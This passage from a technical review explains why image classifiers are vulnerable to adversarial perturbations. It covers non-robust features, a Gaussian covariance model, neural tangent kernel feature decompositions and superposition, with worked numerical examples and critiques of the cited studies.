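The last row is the stricter test because, if every training cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real cats deer and do badly on the test set. Ilyas and colleagues showed this with a control in which the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network. The new network classified only 5.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy was 65.5% when they shifted the test labels in the same way. With perturbations from an ordinary network, accuracy was 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. These perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

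When the labels were random, visible features may have contributed to the accuracy. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust cues in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This explanation works less well for the shifted labels, where the visible shapes point to the wrong class.

If the sensitive directions carry information about the label, adversarial examples should transfer between separately trained networks, since these will learn many of the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the dataset with shifted labels, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that reached higher test accuracy. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result fits the explanation.

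### The covariance model

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which the data alone determine the sensitive directions. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along the i-th of them. The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where

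w = Σ⁻¹μ, or wᵢ = μᵢ/λᵢ in the basis of eigenvectors.

A direction therefore gets a large weight if the classes differ only slightly along it but the data vary even less. The natural length of a perturbation r for the classifier is the Mahalanobis distance √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r), which measures each component in standard deviations of the data, but the attacker is limited in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation along low-variance directions can be short in the ℓ2 norm and very long in the Mahalanobis distance.

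For example, let μ = (1, 0.1) and let the two variances be 1 and 0.0025. The weights are then 1 and 40. The first row of the table describes this classifier, and the last row describes one that uses only the first input.

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | (1, 40) | 98.7% | 9% |
| After adversarial training | (0.84, 0.85) | 86% | 79% |
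| First input only | (1, 0) | 84% | 79% |

The middle row uses a formula that Ilyas and colleagues derive for a slightly simplified form of adversarial training. Training still learns the true mean μ, but replaces each variance λᵢ with

λᵢ/2 + 1/κ + √(λᵢ/κ + λᵢ²/4),

where κ gets smaller as the attacks get stronger. For κ = 10, the variances 1 and 0.0025 become 1.19 and 0.117. The second weight falls from 40 to 0.85 because the classifier now treats the second input as much noisier than it is. The cosine between w and the line joining the class means rises from 0.12 to 0.77, so training also corrects the poor alignment that Gao and colleagues describe as feature compression.

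They also prove a theorem about how the damage depends on the eigenvalues. If the attacker pays a penalty of strength C for the squared length of a perturbation, the attack raises the loss by an amount proportional to

Σᵢ [(Cλᵢ/(Cλᵢ − 1))² − 1].

For C = 500, the first input in the example contributes 0.004 to this sum and the second contributes 24. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal, so that the two ways of measuring length agree. But the loss in this theorem measures how well the model fits the distribution of the inputs, and μ doesn't appear in the result. It therefore also counts low-variance directions that carry no information about the label and have zero weight in the best classifier.

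The covariance model can be restated in terms of singular values. A classifier could first multiply x by Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction a variance of 1, and then apply a simple rule. That matrix has singular values 1/√λᵢ, or 1 and 20 in the example. Measuring the spectrum would correctly reveal strong amplification along the second axis, which occurs because the data vary little in that direction. The model also explains transfer, because classifiers trained on separate samples estimate nearly the same μ and Σ and end up with similar weights.

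The second input here raises accuracy from 84% to 98.7%, so it is useful, unlike the low-variance input in Tanay and Griffin's example of a tilted boundary. More training data or less overfitting would therefore not remove the sensitivity, and making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy.

### Adversarial examples that are not features

An adversarial example need not contain a useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. According to Ilyas and colleagues, training on images relabelled to match these perturbations does not produce a good classifier. Such perturbations exploit peculiarities of one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability.

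Nakkiran's construction also limits what the relabelling experiment can establish about ordinary attacks. An attack may combine a useful pattern with a peculiarity of the network, and high accuracy after relabelling shows only that the useful pattern is present, not how much each contributes. A single network's Jacobian may be enough to explain the peculiar part, because that part does not transfer between models.

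Li and colleagues question both halves of the argument about features. To test usefulness, they built datasets by the matching procedure and trained networks on them by four methods. They then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on unaltered images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, images matched to an ordinary network gave a ratio of 0.65 with supervised training but 0.07 with contrastive learning. Images matched to an adversarially trained network gave 0.88 and 0.78, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

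That conclusion may be too strong. Contrastive learning doesn't use labels to form its representation, so its training does little to preserve a faint pattern that doesn't match the visible content of the image. A pattern can predict the label in real photographs and still be useless to such a method. The result does explain why attacks transfer poorly between training methods, since the methods rely on different patterns.

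They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Under ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, a network trained in the ordinary way on images matched to an adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 18.9%, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 and images matched to an ℓ∞-robust network, the accuracy was only 3.5%, and contrastive learning gave 0.2%. This test is also harder, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 images. Training on so-called robust images makes a network somewhat less fragile, but it isn't a substitute for adversarial training.

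### Splitting a network by the eigenvectors of its kernel

The covariance model applies to linear classifiers. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, carry out a similar analysis for very wide neural networks. For each image x, let φ(x) be the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its weights. The neural tangent kernel is

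Θ(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′),

which measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. If a network is extremely wide, starts from suitable random weights and takes small training steps, its kernel stays almost constant. With a squared-error loss, the trained network then computes

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where X stands for the training images and Y for their labels.

The matrix Θ(X, X) has perpendicular unit eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. Tsilivis and Kempe use them to write f as a sum of features,

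f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) (Θ(x, X) vᵢ)(vᵢ·Y).

A singular value decomposition makes the role of λᵢ clearer. Stack the vectors φ(x) for all training images into a matrix. Its singular values are √λᵢ, and if pᵢ is the corresponding right singular vector, then

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = ((vᵢ·Y)/√λᵢ) (pᵢ·φ(x)).

When λᵢ is small, pᵢ·φ(x) hardly varies over the training images, and the network has to multiply it by a large factor, 1/√λᵢ as in the covariance model, to fit the labels. The feature's fragility also depends on how quickly pᵢ·φ(x) changes with the pixels, so a small λᵢ alone doesn't prove that the feature is fragile. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves, for its definition of robustness, that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

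Tsilivis and Kempe found this pattern in experiments on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes. They measured each feature's accuracy on its own, with and without a fast-gradient-sign attack. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to stay accurate under attack, and several had a recognisable meaning, such as the image's main colour or its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues looked like noise and predicted the label well, but failed under attack. The leading features were similar for several fully connected and convolutional kernels.

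The largest eigenvalues of the kernel therefore belong to robust features. This is consistent with the largest singular values of the Jacobian belonging to the most sensitive input directions, because a kernel eigenvalue measures how strongly a pattern varies across the training images, not how strongly the output responds to the pixels. In the covariance model, too, the direction with the smallest variance gets the highest gain.

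The network learns the robust features first. After time t at learning rate η, it has fitted a share 1 − e^(−ηλᵢt) of feature i, where λᵢ is the feature's eigenvalue. If one feature has eigenvalue 100 and another has eigenvalue 1, the network has fitted only 4.5% of the second when it has fitted 99% of the first. Stopping early should therefore reduce the network's reliance on fragile features, with some loss of accuracy.

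The kernel also predicts that adversarial examples transfer between networks. It depends on the architecture and the training data but not on the random starting weights, so an attacker can use it to compute a perturbation without access to any trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units. On images of cars and planes, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the kernel's perturbations reduced accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, eventually to 0%. After subtracting each network's output before training, which varies with the random starting weights, they found that the loss gradients of different networks all pointed in nearly the same direction as the kernel's.

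When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the most robust features, a classifier for cars and planes gained some robustness, but a classifier for all ten digits could not reach useful accuracy without becoming fragile again. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results on robust training images.

Networks used in practice are narrower and train with larger steps, so their kernels change during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked this change in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training changed the kernel's eigenvectors quickly at first and then left them almost fixed. It also concentrated more of the spectrum in the top 20 eigenvalues than ordinary training did, and made the kernel's overall size orders of magnitude smaller. Adversarial training therefore changed the network's features as well as the weight it gave them, so its success can't be due only to a lower gain on the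 same features.

### Features that share dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose that adversarial vulnerability comes from how a network stores information. A layer with m dimensions can have at most m perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than m features in that layer, some of their directions must overlap, and changing one feature also changes the values read for others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works on ordinary inputs as long as few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that ordinary data rarely contain.

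Stevinson and colleagues used a toy task with k classes, each with several inputs that count as evidence for it. Most inputs are zero, and the correct class is the one whose evidence has the largest sum. The network compresses the input to h = Wₑx, which has m < k entries, and then computes the logits W_d h. Because the rule for the correct class is known, they could check that a perturbation changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

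Suppose four classes have one input each and share two dimensions, so that classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions along one axis and classes 2 and 4 along the other. The network's logits are

x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂.

The network correctly classifies x = (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) as class 1, since the first logit, 0.7, is greater than the second, 0.5. Changing every input by 0.06, with signs (−, +, +, −), gives (0.74, 0.66, 0.16, 0.04). The first two logits are now 0.58 and 0.62, so the network classifies the changed x as class 2, although the first input is still the largest. The attack works partly through inputs 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2.

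Superposition also affects the singular values of the Jacobian. They are 2, 2, 0 and 0 for this small network, while a network with four separate dimensions would have four singular values of 1. More generally, if k unit vectors share m dimensions and the network reads each class along the direction in which it stores it, the largest singular value is at least k/m. But a high gain isn't enough to make the network vulnerable. With three classes spaced evenly in two dimensions, the singular values are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, but each logit equals 1.5 times the difference between that input and the average of all three, so the network always chooses correctly. This network loses only the direction (1, 1, 1), which has no effect on the right answer, while the four-class network loses directions that affect it.

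Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising the logit of class t relative to class s points along Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), where w_t and w_s are rows of W_d. In their experiments, iterative attacks had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. This agreement is unsurprising, because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the logit difference. Their other interventions are stronger evidence. When m equalled k, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With m fixed, adding classes lowered robust accuracy. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not perturb that class's inputs.

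They then used the toy network to study transfer. If one network's hidden representation is a rotated copy of another's, the rotation cancels in Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), so both networks have the same best perturbation. Whether training produces such copies depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two hidden dimensions from different random starting weights and compared 45 pairs in each condition:

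- When the inputs were independent, the classes ended up in different arrangements in different networks, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the inputs of pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

This is the clearest demonstration that correlations in the data can make separate networks share sensitive directions. All the networks had the same size and nearly the same accuracy, so neither size nor accuracy can explain the difference in transfer.

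Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final matrix of a vision transformer. They compared how strongly each attack pushed towards each class, excluding the original and target classes, with the overlaps between the rows of the final matrix. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

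The correlations show that overlaps shape the attacks, but not that overlaps cause the vulnerability. Let H be the Jacobian of the narrow layer with respect to the image. A small step along the gradient of a logit difference changes the logit of class c in proportion to w_cᵀHHᵀ(w_t − w_s). If H stretches the layer's dimensions about equally, this change is roughly proportional to the overlap w_cᵀ(w_t − w_s), so the correlations would appear whether the perturbation needed to fool the network is large or small. The network with a two-dimensional narrow layer also classified only 58.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with a ten-dimensional layer.

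Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition can be sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues easily fooled a logistic regression trained on two kinds of digit, even though it has a single output and nothing to store in superposition. The overlaps between classes were similar in image networks trained from different starting weights, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, which makes transfer plausible there too. But the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the toy networks, which consist only of the narrow layer and the final matrix. Two vision transformers could arrange the classes identically in the last layer and still respond to different pixels, because the earlier layers determine H.
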